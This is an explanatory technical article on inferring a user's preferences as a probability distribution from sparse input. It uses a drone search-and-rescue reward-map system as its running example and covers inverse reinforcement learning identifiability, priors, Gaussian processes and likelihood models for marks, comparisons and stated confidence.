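# Inferring What a User Wants as a Probability Distribution When Data Are Sparse

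## What is inferred, and what a single best guess leaves out

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from a record of what they did, such as choices they made, corrections they gave, or places they marked on a map. This record is often short. A system acting on it can commit to the single best guess about what the person wants, or it can keep a probability distribution over all the guesses that fit the record.

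A rescuer looking for an overdue backpacker in the mountains may have a camera drone, a map on a tablet, and little time to say where the drone should look. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) presents RINAO, a system built for this situation and tested with ten public-safety experts. The software divides the map into square cells, 100 metres on a side in the trial. The operator marks a few points, blue for places to visit and red for places to avoid, and can also draw areas and give directions that refer to them. The software must use these inputs to produce a value for every cell, including the thousands that the operator never touched.

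A rule that gives each place, action or outcome a number for how much the user values it is a reward function. Over physical space it becomes a reward map, with one value per cell. Nobody could learn thousands of separate values from a handful of points, so the software describes each cell by its features, which are measured properties such as closeness to a trail or to a stream, and assumes that the value is a weighted sum:

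value of a cell = (trail weight × closeness to a trail) + (stream weight × closeness to a stream) + …

A weight is how much the operator values one unit of a feature, and it can be negative. The features come from public map data, but the weights are unknown.

A point estimate is a single best guess at the weights, with no record of how uncertain it is. The alternative begins with a prior, a distribution over the weights the operator might have before anyone has seen a mark. It also needs a likelihood, the assumed probability that an operator with given weights would produce the marks on the map. Together they determine the posterior, the distribution over weights once the marks are in. Bayes' rule connects the three. With w for the weights and D for the marks,

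P(w | D) = P(D | w) × P(w) / P(D)

The denominator is the probability of the marks averaged over the prior, and it serves only to make the posterior sum to one.

### One mark, two explanations

Suppose the operator has placed one visit mark, on a cell where a trail crosses a stream. The only two hypotheses are that the operator values trails and is indifferent to streams, or the reverse. A cell with the valued feature is worth 1 and any other cell 0. Quick first sweeps usually follow trails, so the prior is 0.6 for trails and 0.4 for streams. Suppose also that when the operator marks a cell, the mark is "visit" with probability 0.8 if the cell is worth 1 and 0.5 if it is worth 0.

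The crossing is worth 1 either way, so the likelihood is 0.8 under both hypotheses, and the posterior is 0.6 to 0.4 again. The best guess is "trails".

| Cell | Value if trails matter | Value if streams matter | Value under the best guess | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trail only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Stream only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best guess ranks the crossing equal to an isolated stretch of trail, although the crossing is a good place to search whichever hypothesis is true and the trail might not be. It also rules out the stream, despite its 40% probability.

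A single best guess also leaves out the probabilities needed to update it when the operator makes another mark. Suppose the operator now puts a visit mark on a stream-only cell. Trails score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and streams 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so streams become slightly more probable, 52% to 48%. If the odds before this mark had been 99 to 1 for trails, trails would still be at 98% after it. The best guess before the mark is trails in both cases, so someone who had kept only that guess could not work out whether to abandon it.

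The last column of the table, like a single map, has just one number per cell. That column is enough for one flight, judged on its average result, if the operator will provide no more input. More generally, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that one can plan for the average objective if nothing can resolve the uncertainty about it, but that this is invalid once further evidence about the objective may arrive. A rescue operator with a tablet steadily supplies such evidence; one of the experts in the RINAO trial revised the inputs 17 times.

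A system can also compute uncertainty without showing it. RINAO can produce a variance for every cell, but its screen displays only the inferred value, as circles of different sizes. Ray and colleagues left the uncertainty out to limit the operator's workload.

### Too few marks, or the wrong kind

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) gives two reasons why a single inferred reward function can mislead, which need different remedies. The first is a shortage of data. In the RINAO trial, one expert supplied six points, all places to visit, along with two priorities and one verbal direction, for a search area of nearly 4,000 cells. The model had seven weights to fit, six for geographic features and one for the direction. When every point is a place to visit, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so without a prior there is no finite best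 guess. More points would help here, and another expert placed 190.

The other reason is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour however much of it the system sees. In a valley where the trail follows the stream the whole way, every cell is as close to one as to the other, so a cell's value depends only on the sum of the two weights. Trail and stream weights of 2 and 0 give every mark the same probability as weights of 0 and 2, or 3 and −1. Even a thousand marks in that valley would not change the relative probabilities that the prior gave these possibilities. The differences between them start to matter when the drone flies into the next valley, where the trail leaves the stream and climbs a ridge.

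Watching whole routes instead of isolated marks does not remove the difficulty. Researchers encountered it early in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the simple cases. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the observed one. Rescaling a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The same behaviour can also be optimal under two substantively different rewards. For example, an operator who always flies up a certain trail to a meadow may value the trail or the meadow.

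Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of a reward function behaviour leaves undetermined. They assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, and that the person takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. With n situations and k possible actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each situation must sum to one, so behaviour provides only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers free. A map of 100 cells with eight directions of flight has 800 unknowns and 700 facts.

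Their theorem also describes the freedom. Pick any long-run value v(s) you like for each situation s. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a, λ sets how random the person's choices are, γ is the discount on future reward, and T gives the probability of moving to each next situation s′. The sum runs over s′. Behaviour reflects the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what it leads to, and observing the person in a single environment does not separate the two.

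Observing behaviour in a different environment can reduce the ambiguity in the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward drives behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. In the example of the trail and the stream, the next valley, with its ridge, provides the second environment. But the proof assumes exact knowledge of both policies. With estimated policies, the answer can be unstable if the equations that link the two environments are close to degenerate. Tying the reward to a few features also removes most of the free parameters, but only by assumption, and the valley example shows that some ambiguity can remain even then.

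Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it is often unnecessary to identify the reward uniquely, because all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome. For example, adding 5 to every cell doesn't change any choice between flights of equal length. Scale can matter, however, because in RINAO's design a planner can add the operator's map to its own baseline reward. Doubling the map then changes how it trades off against, say, battery use. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves for this additive case that two reward functions that differ by more than a constant lead to different optimal behaviour in some possible task, even if that task has not come up yet.

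### Preferences, slips and the missing person

Uncertainty about the weights is uncertainty about what the operator wants. The same search involves two other kinds of uncertainty, and more data or more flying affects each differently.

Operators sometimes mark the wrong cell or, in a hurry, pick red instead of blue. Ray and colleagues set an accuracy parameter at 0.9, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the operator meant the opposite of a given mark. The posterior over the weights tightens as marks accumulate, but each new mark is still just as likely to be a mistake.

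Some of what looks like noise is really information that the observer lacks. The operator may have just heard on the radio that a ground team has covered the north slope. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists model random-looking choices in this way, as the best choices of people who see more than the analyst does. Much of machine learning assumes instead that the chooser randomises. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that in their standard forms the two accounts give identical choice probabilities, so a log of choices cannot tell them apart. (A wrong model of how the person chooses is a separate hazard, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that watching the person's behaviour cannot resolve it.)

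The backpacker's location is also unknown. This is uncertainty about the world, and it has its own literature. In *HARPS* (2021), a drone pursues a moving target on the ground while an operator with access to camera feeds reports what they show. The software maintains a belief about the target's location and updates it with each report. The operator's goal is known throughout. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Path Planning for Search and Rescue* (2020) builds its model of the lost person from prior beliefs and from movement patterns in past missions.

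One mark can bear on either question. An operator who marks the stream may think the backpacker followed it down, or may want pictures of the banks because the ground team cannot reach them. A pass with a thermal camera can give evidence about the first possibility, but only the operator can settle the second. One expert in the RINAO trial marked the places that would attract a lost person. Those marks expressed a belief about the world, but the software turned them into value like any others. This does little harm on a first sweep. But once the drone has searched the stream and found nobody, the belief should weaken, while a wish for pictures of the banks would not change for that reason.

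### From one reward function to a distribution

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover a cost function by observing optimal control, and by the 1970s economists were estimating preferences from choices. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning under the name IRL, which means finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment.

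In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. They characterised the set of all reward functions that make an observed policy optimal, found that it was large, and called this problem degeneracy. To choose one, they used a heuristic that picks the reward function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives, although the evidence gives no reason to prefer that function.

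In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used the expert's actions as evidence to update a prior over reward functions, which gave a posterior distribution rather than a single best guess. In their four-state example, the expert keeps returning to one state, from which chance transitions sometimes lead to two others. A high reward in any one of the three would explain this behaviour. They also showed that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier heuristic algorithm returns the MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori, the single most probable reward function under the posterior) for a prior that favours rewards near zero, so its point estimate depends on an implicit prior. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the posterior mean, because a posterior over rewards typically has several peaks and the highest may represent it badly.

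Bajgar and colleagues observe that point estimates nevertheless remained the usual choice in large applications. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, learned from 110 million trips. Scarce data is much less of a concern there than for a rescuer with six points on a map.

Russell later turned the technical point into a general proposal for building AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* condenses the argument. He writes that AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world in the 1980s but mostly failed to notice that they should treat the objective as uncertain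 too. He models the problem as an assistance game, in which the human knows the payoff and the robot has only a prior over it, which it updates as the two interact. The person in an assistance game may be trying to teach the machine, whereas IRL assumes the person acts as if no machine were present. The rescue operator is closer to the person in an assistance game, since the marks exist only to direct the drone.

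## Choosing the features of the map and the prior

Bayes' rule can only reweight possibilities that the designer has included. The example of the trail and the stream included two, so no number of marks could have shown that the operator cared about cliffs. The designer must decide which possibilities to include and how probable each one is before the user has done anything. When an operator supplies six marks for nearly 4,000 cells, these decisions can affect the map as much as the marks do.

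### Weights on a list of features

RINAO's distribution ranges over weights. Write a cell's features as a list φ and the weights as a list θ, and the weighted sum becomes r = θᵀφ. If the distribution over the weights has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, each cell has

mean value = μᵀφ  and  variance = φᵀΣφ

The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each weight, and the other entries are covariances, which measure how the errors in two weights vary together. In the valley where the trail follows the stream, the marks determine only the sum of the trail and stream weights. Suppose each weight has a variance of 5 and their covariance is −4.9. A cell with both features then has a variance of 5 + 5 − 2 × 4.9 = 0.2, while a trail-only cell in the next valley has a variance of 5. Software that kept only the variances would compute 10 for the first valley, and so assign the most uncertainty to the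 place with the most evidence.

Ray and colleagues take six features from public map data: roads, trails, structures, flow lines (streams and other water channels), water bodies and tree canopy. They compute closeness as exp(−distance/resolution), where the resolution is the width of a grid cell. With 100-metre cells, closeness to a trail is 1 on the trail, 0.37 at 100 metres, 0.14 at 200 and 0.007 at 500. The operator can choose a different cell width, which changes what a weight means. With 500-metre cells, a place 100 metres from the trail has a closeness of 0.82.

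This representation works well with few marks, because one mark on a trail is evidence about every trail on the map. But value must rise or fall steadily with distance from the trail, so no trail weight can represent an operator who wants the strip 200 to 300 metres away because a ground team is already walking the trail itself. The effects of different features also add up independently, so the representation cannot express that trees matter only near water.

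More dangerously, the variance formula gives almost no variance to places far from every mapped feature. A bare ridge 500 metres from every such feature has closeness values near zero, so its value and variance are also near zero. Even if each of the six weights has a variance of 10, the standard deviation of the ridge's value is only 0.05. The model therefore puts almost all the probability on values near zero, although it has no information about ridges. Of the features that the software lacked, the experts in the trial considered peaks and ridges most often.

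### Features that the operator draws

An operator can fill some of these gaps by hand. In RINAO, the operator sketches an area, names it, and combines it with "go" or "don't go" and one of eleven labels (eight compass directions, "inside", "near" and "outside"). "Go north of the meadow" adds one feature, with its own weight, to every cell. The feature's value is the probability that the label "north of the meadow" fits that cell.

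The software gets this probability from a softmax function, which turns a set of scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a cell at position x,

p(class i | x) = exp(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼᵀx + bⱼ)

Each class corresponds to a region, such as the interior of the sketch or the ground beyond one of its edges. The software derives w and b from the sketch, placing the boundaries between classes along its border. A sampling step then estimates how well each label describes each class, and the feature is the average of those estimates, weighted by the class probabilities.

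A simplified meadow has one straight northern edge and two classes, "inside" and "north". Let the score for "inside" be 0 and the score for "north" be 0.02 times the distance in metres beyond the edge, with distances inside the meadow counted as negative. The probability of "north" is then 0.5 on the edge, 0.88 at 100 metres beyond it and 0.12 at 100 metres inside it.

*Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023) describes RINAO's predecessor, which accepted only convex sketches. RINAO accepts any outline with up to twenty corners. It cuts an irregular shape into convex pieces and takes the highest probability that any piece gives. This is quick, but in a U-shaped meadow a cell in one of the arms can count as north of the meadow because it lies north of the base.

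People also differ over what "near" covers. In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) replaced hand-set boundaries with a network trained partly on human answers. They showed 56 crowdworkers locations on maps of Bangkok and Washington, DC, and asked whether phrases such as "next to" described them. For a building with several entrances, the network learned to mark a separate area at each entrance as "in front of" the building. On average, it predicted people's answers about as well as the experts' rules, with less variation.

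A drawn area can also express a prohibition, but only weakly. When the operator outlines a no-fly area, RINAO adds a high-priority wish to "go outside" it. This gives every cell outside the area a large bonus in the reward map, but other features can outweigh that bonus, so a real prohibition has to be a constraint on the planner. For example, if the bonus is 6 and the operator has also prioritised trails and streams at 6 each, a cell inside the no-fly area where a trail crosses a stream scores 12, while a cell outside with neither scores 6.

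### Gaussian processes

Instead of fixing the shape of each feature's effect, a designer can put the distribution on the value function itself. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′, and so determines how far evidence at one place carries to another. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

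k(x, x′) = exp(−κ/2 × |x − x′|²)

which is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger κ makes it fall faster.

Suppose the operator gives one trail cell a rating of 1, with an error variance of 0.25. One model has a single trail weight with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1. The other is a Gaussian process over map coordinates with the same prior mean and variance in every cell and a kernel that falls to 0.61 at 300 metres. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the value after the rating.

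| Cell | Trail weight | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| The rated cell | 0.80 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.45 |
| On the trail, 300 m further along | 0.80 ± 0.45 | 0.49 ± 0.84 |
| On the trail, 900 m further along | 0.80 ± 0.45 | 0.01 ± 1.00 |
| 300 m off the trail | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.49 ± 0.84 |
| 900 m off the trail | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 1.00 |

Away from the rated cell, the Gaussian process returns to its prior, with an average of zero and full uncertainty. This represents the uncertainty about the ridge more accurately, but it leaves evidence about the trail unused. Six marks, each informative to a radius of about 300 metres, would cover at most 4% of the search area in the trial.

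The usual remedy is to apply the kernel to features instead of coordinates. A stream cell in the next valley then counts as close to a marked stream cell in this one, and the values of unfamiliar combinations of features remain uncertain. The model can also assign the highest value to the strip 200 to 300 metres from a trail. A linear model with a Gaussian prior on its weights is itself a Gaussian process, with the kernel φᵀΣφ′, so choosing between the two models means choosing a kernel. No kernel on features can distinguish two cells with identical recorded features.

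Chu and Ghahramani (2005) showed how to learn such a function from comparisons in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They assume that each option has a hidden value, put a Gaussian process prior on the values, and treat each choice as noisy evidence of which value is higher. They choose the kernel settings that make the observed choices most probable. In a version of the kernel with a separate κ for each feature, a κ near zero means the feature hardly matters.

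They tested the method on five datasets where a known number, such as a house price, decided which of two items was "preferred". It made fewer errors than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on all five, and significantly fewer on three. Using separate κ values cut the error rate from 12.9% to 10.4% on the housing data, which had 13 features and 700 training pairs. On a chemistry dataset with 27 features and only 100 pairs, it raised the error rate from 14.4% to 16.6%, a difference of about one standard deviation across repeated trials. A handful of marks provides even less data for fitting a kernel, and the kernel's width is effectively another part of the prior.

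When someone measures a quantity directly with Gaussian error, the variance depends only on where they measured. *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) relies on this property to plan surveys. When the data are choices, the variance in Chu and Ghahramani's formula also depends on the fitted values, because a choice between two nearly equal options gives more information about their difference than a choice with an obvious winner.

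Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, brought the approach to robots, with people comparing whole movements. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so they fix the value at one arbitrary reference point to zero and build this into the kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ|x − x′|²) − exp(−θ|x − x̄|² − θ|x′ − x̄|²)

Here x̄ is the reference point and θ is a width setting. The variance is 1 − 1 = 0 at x̄ and grows with distance from x̄, so it measures uncertainty about how much better or worse an option is than the reference.

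In the paper's user study, ten people taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, to which each person had given different scores. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. After 15 comparisons chosen to be informative, the Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of people's further choices, and a linear model 62%. Each person answered only five test questions, so the difference is six answers out of 50. People rated the Gaussian process's shots 6.9 out of 9 on average, and the linear model's 3.4.

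The task also suited the Gaussian process, because a linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme and so can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process could reach the same accuracy. Bıyık and colleagues add that their method becomes computationally heavy with many features. For a rescuer with six marks, a linear model is a reasonable start if the features are good. The extra flexibility of a Gaussian process is worthwhile when someone expects preferences to peak at a middle value.

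Both models give each option one hidden value. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* relaxes this assumption to allow for people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also covers people with several conflicting values and people who cannot tell similar options apart.

### Costs from a neural network

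Sometimes nobody can list the right features in advance. A vehicle crossing rough ground, for example, may have to judge grass, slopes and gravel from laser scans. A neural network can learn to map the scan to a cost for each cell. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) trained such networks on about an hour of human driving. The map covers 80 by 80 metres in half-metre cells, with 12 measurements per cell.

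A network with tens or hundreds of thousands of parameters can make confident mistakes on terrain that the driver rarely visited. To detect these cases, the system uses an ensemble of 16 networks, with one picked at random to update for each training example. Where the 16 networks' costs for a cell disagree, the system treats that cell as uncertain.

This spread is not a posterior. It uses no explicit prior, and networks with the same design and data can all be wrong in the same way. Triest and colleagues also trained ensembles of linear models. When they switched from the average prediction to the most pessimistic few, the neural cost maps changed on grass and slopes, but the linear ones barely changed. In theory, their fitting method has a single best set of linear weights for a given dataset, so 16 linear fits should agree however little data there is. With little data, a Bayesian posterior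 over the same weights would be wide.

On a 1.6-kilometre course, a safety driver had to intervene seven times when the vehicle used a hand-built cost map, and three or four times when it used a learned one. The measured gap between predicted and actual driving paths was 1.79 for the best neural ensemble, 1.85 for the linear one and 3.22 for the hand-built map. So most of the improvement came from learning the costs from driving, and little from the network's flexibility.

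A few marks on a tablet provide far less data than an hour of driving, so most of the learning has to happen before a new user makes them. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) uses a person's preferences between terrains, and the strength of each preference, as inputs to the cost map. A slight preference for gravel over grass should then produce a small difference in cost.

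### How the prior fills the gaps

Where the marks provide no information, the posterior equals the prior. Ray and colleagues give the weight of each map feature a Gaussian prior, N(0, 10), which favours neither visiting nor avoiding it. A feature the operator sketches gets N(1.5, 6), because someone who draws an area and writes an instruction about it is probably interested in it. If the operator lists a feature as a priority, its prior becomes N(6, 3). Ray and colleagues tuned these numbers by hand, using data from the earlier system and from pilot sessions.

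They do not state whether the second number is a variance or a standard deviation. The chance that a prioritised feature has a negative weight is about 1 in 3,800 if the number is a variance and 1 in 44 if it is a standard deviation.

The effect of the prior's width is easiest to see with one weight. In RINAO's model, leaving aside slips, a point on a cell of value r is a "visit" point with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). Suppose an operator places six visit points on a trail, far from any other feature, and the prior on the trail weight has a mean of zero. The MAP estimate of the weight depends heavily on the prior's variance:

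| Prior variance | MAP estimate of the weight | Implied chance that a trail point means "visit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 56% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | over 99.9% |

With the narrowest prior, six consistent marks hardly change the estimate. If the operator's true weight is 3, it lies about nine posterior standard deviations from the estimate, so the stated uncertainty is also far too small. Raising the estimate to 2 would take 168 visit points, and only one expert in the trial placed that many.

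A very wide prior has the opposite fault. Six visit marks put no upper limit on the weight, so the prior determines its scale. The second and third rows of the table correspond to the two readings of N(0, 10), and the drone could use more battery to reach a trail under one than under the other.

A wide prior is not neutral either, because it puts substantial probability on extreme operators. If 10 is the variance, N(0, 10) implies a 35% chance, before any marks arrive, that the operator's visit probability on trails is above 95% or below 5%. If 10 is the standard deviation, the chance is 77%. One way to check the prior is to draw weights from it, generate the marks they imply, and ask an experienced rescuer whether real operators behave like that.

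### Priors learned from earlier users

Hand-tuning becomes less necessary when other people have used the system before. A hierarchical prior treats each user's weights as a draw from a population,

θᵢ ~ N(m, S)

and learns the population's mean m and covariance S from earlier users. S can also contain correlations. If people who value trails more than average also tend to value roads, with a correlation of 0.5 and equal spreads, then learning that a user's trail weight is 2 above average raises the expected road weight by 1, without a single mark on a road.

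*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) used such a population model for several experts who attempt the same task with different preferences. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) learned a prior from demonstrations of other tasks, so that a few demonstrations could be enough for a new one.

A single Gaussian describes some populations badly. If half of all operators love trails and half avoid them, its average falls where nobody is. A mixture of user types avoids this. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use one as one of two ways to predict, from up to five answers, what a new user of a language-model assistant wants, including preferences that the system never asked about. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization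 from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, build up a mixture as users arrive one after another. Both studies tested simulated users. (A language model can also write a prior when there are no earlier users.)

With a learned prior, the software needs more evidence to infer the preferences of unusual people. In the earlier example, one visit mark on a stream-only cell, which multiplies the odds in favour of streams by 1.6, overturned a prior of 0.6 for trails. If 95 of 100 earlier operators valued trails and the software uses that share as its prior, a new operator who values streams must make seven such marks before the software favours streams.

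If all 100 operators had valued trails and the software used that share as its prior, streams would have a probability of zero, and no number of marks could raise it. A hierarchical model treats the true share as unknown. If every share was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next operator values streams is 1 in 102, and ten stream marks are enough to overcome that prior.

Real data show similar effects. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) tested predictions of which research individual scientists would favour, changing only the population prior and keeping each person's feedback and the adaptation method the same. Scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, so the sparse individual feedback had not overridden the prior. In the recommendation data of *Don't Waste It* (2025), small groups of users generally received worse recommendations than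 large ones. Giving each group its own part of the model helped the small groups most.

Delaying the population prior is one way to protect unusual users. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for eliciting preferences, withholds the prior during the first round of questions so that the average user's concerns do not determine the topics. It adds the prior once the user's own concerns have emerged. The drawback is that other people's answers cannot inform the earliest questions, when data are scarcest.

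Ray and colleagues designed RINAO not to learn from past incidents. It starts afresh each time it processes the operator's inputs, because a mission's needs can change suddenly and incidents differ too much for old preferences to be a reliable guide. The researchers suggest that a future version could learn from one operator over time, since people differ in what they mean by "near" or "far". An operator's use of these words probably carries over from one search to the next much better than the choice of which valley to search.

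## Modelling what each mark, comparison or correction reveals

The likelihood determines how far each piece of evidence moves the belief about the operator's weights away from the prior. If the pieces are independent once the weights are known, the software multiplies their probabilities, so marks, route choices and joystick nudges can all update the same posterior. Each type of evidence needs its own formula, because marking a map is a different kind of decision from steering a drone.

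### Marked points

In RINAO, only the marked points enter through the likelihood. Drawn areas add features, and priorities change the prior. Slips aside, the probability of each colour follows the same logistic function σ of the cell's value r as in the example of the prior's width:

P(visit | r) = σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ)  and  P(avoid | r) = 1 − σ(r)

The formula takes the location of each mark as given and uses only its colour. If an operator puts six visit marks on trails and none near a lake, they may well have no interest in lakes, but the formula leaves the prior on the lake weight unchanged. Software could instead treat each mark as a choice among all the cells on the map, so that the lack of marks near lakes would be evidence about the lake weight. But it would then also infer less interest in places that the operator had not got round to marking.

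Slips are a problem for the plain logistic formula. If the operator values a cell at 5, the formula gives a red mark there a probability of only 0.7%, so one careless tap is strong evidence that the cell is worth much less. The accuracy parameter that Ray and colleagues set at 0.9, written α, limits the damage by allowing for such slips:

P(visit | r) = 0.9 σ(r) + 0.1 (1 − σ(r)) = 0.1 + 0.8 σ(r)

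This probability always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so one mark can favour one value of a cell over another by at most 9 to 1. The plain formula has no such limit. A visit mark favours a value of 5 over a value of −5 by 148 to 1 under the plain formula, but by 8.5 to 1 when α is 0.9.

Suppose the software assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the operator values trail cells at 5 and that the operator is indifferent to them. The operator does value trail cells and places three visit marks on them, then taps red on a trail cell by mistake.

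| | Plain logistic | With α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds after three visit marks | 7.8 to 1 for valuing trails | 5.7 to 1 for valuing trails |
| Odds after the mistaken red mark | 9.5 to 1 against | 1.2 to 1 for |
| Further visit marks needed to make up for the mistake | 7 | 3 |

An operator who places 190 points can absorb a few mistakes under either formula, but one who places only six might never supply the seven that the plain formula requires. The other formula protects against mistakes, but it also gives correct marks less weight, as the first row shows.

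Ray and colleagues also intend α to cover marks that reflect something the model leaves out, but it is less suited to this because the formula treats each such mark as an independent error. Suppose an operator who values trails puts red marks on three trail cells because they lie under cliffs, and the software has no feature for cliffs. Each mark favours indifference over valuing trails by 4.7 to 1, and the three together by 107 to 1, although all three have the same cause. Using a fixed α also means assuming that every operator is equally careful.

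### Comparisons

Instead of marking a map, the operator might choose between two options. The standard formula for such a choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

In the plain logistic model, a visit mark is equivalent to choosing a cell over one worth 0. In a comparison, any feature that both options share cancels out. If the operator prefers a cell where the trail crosses the stream to an otherwise identical trail cell, the difference in value is the stream weight alone. The comparison therefore helps distinguish the stream weight from the trail weight, which a mark on the crossing can't do. No pair of cells makes this possible in the valley where the trail follows the stream the whole way.

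Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so an operator who picks the trail over the stream may still want neither searched. Red marks on both would show this.

The probit model replaces the logistic function with Φ, the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (2018) gives the usual form:

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / (√2 × noise))

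The noise is the standard deviation of the error in how the person judges each option, and the √2 appears because a comparison involves two such errors. With suitable scaling, the logistic and probit curves are almost identical for close choices, but they give very different probabilities for surprising ones. If one option is better by 8, the probability of choosing the worse one is about 3 in 10,000 under the logistic model and about 1 in 800,000 under the scaled probit model. A careless answer can therefore distort the inferred preferences more under the probit model.

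### Hesitation as evidence

People often know when an answer is shaky. Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, ask for a confidence level with each comparison, from "very confident" to "very uncertain", and use it to set the noise in a probit model:

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / u)

Each level has its own value of u, which is larger for more hesitant answers. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to personalise a game controller's vibration, with five levels and noise scales chosen through pilot studies and simulations. The table applies these scales to an operator who chooses a pass along the stream over one along the trail. The last column compares the hypothesis that the stream is better by 1 with the hypothesis that the trail is better by 1.

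| Stated confidence | Noise scale | Odds in favour of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unsure) | 9.0 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 14 to 1 |
| 5 (very sure) | 0.01 | effectively certain |

An answer given with the lowest level of confidence barely changes the model's belief about what the person wants. A mistaken answer given with the highest level would be almost impossible to correct, which is one reason to keep some noise in the model however confident the person is. Zhang and colleagues add a small constant amount.

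Hesitation could also mean that the two options are about equally good, but the formula does not capture this. With u = 9, a very unsure choice of the stream has a probability of 0.63 if the stream is better by 3 and 0.5 if the two are equal. The hesitant answer therefore slightly favours a large difference over no difference. Peng and colleagues rely on the prior to keep the estimated values close, because it gives both options the same average value and a weak answer changes the estimates little. They set the four values of u so that, after a single comparison, the estimated difference falls in equal steps from its maximum to nearly zero. This works less well once earlier answers have separated the estimates, because a hesitant answer cannot bring them closer again.

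In simulations of room temperature, objects on a table and driving, the reward functions learned by the new method had correlations of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.88 with the true ones. The best of three earlier Gaussian-process methods reached 0.91, 0.80 and 0.73. But the simulations computed each stated confidence from the true difference in value, so the new method received accurate information that the others did not.

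People differ in what they mean by "confident". Peng and colleagues therefore asked eight participants to pretend to have a given set of temperature preferences, and recorded how confident each person said they were about 50 pairs of temperatures with known differences in value. They used the answers to set u for each person. On a second set of assigned preferences, participants rated the learned functions 7.2 on average with this calibration, 5.0 with the same u for everyone, and 5.5 when the method ignored confidence. Using confidence without calibration still improved accuracy in that test, and in a later task with a mobile robot it was rated higher than ignoring confidence, 6.5 against 5.3. With eight people, the evidence for calibration is stronger than the evidence about uncalibrated confidence.

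Zhang and colleagues used one noise scale for all 13 participants and correctly predicted 92.3% of later choices after 40 comparisons. Each person answered only four test questions, several of them deliberately easy. The study did not include a version without confidence ratings, so the result does not show how much the ratings contributed.

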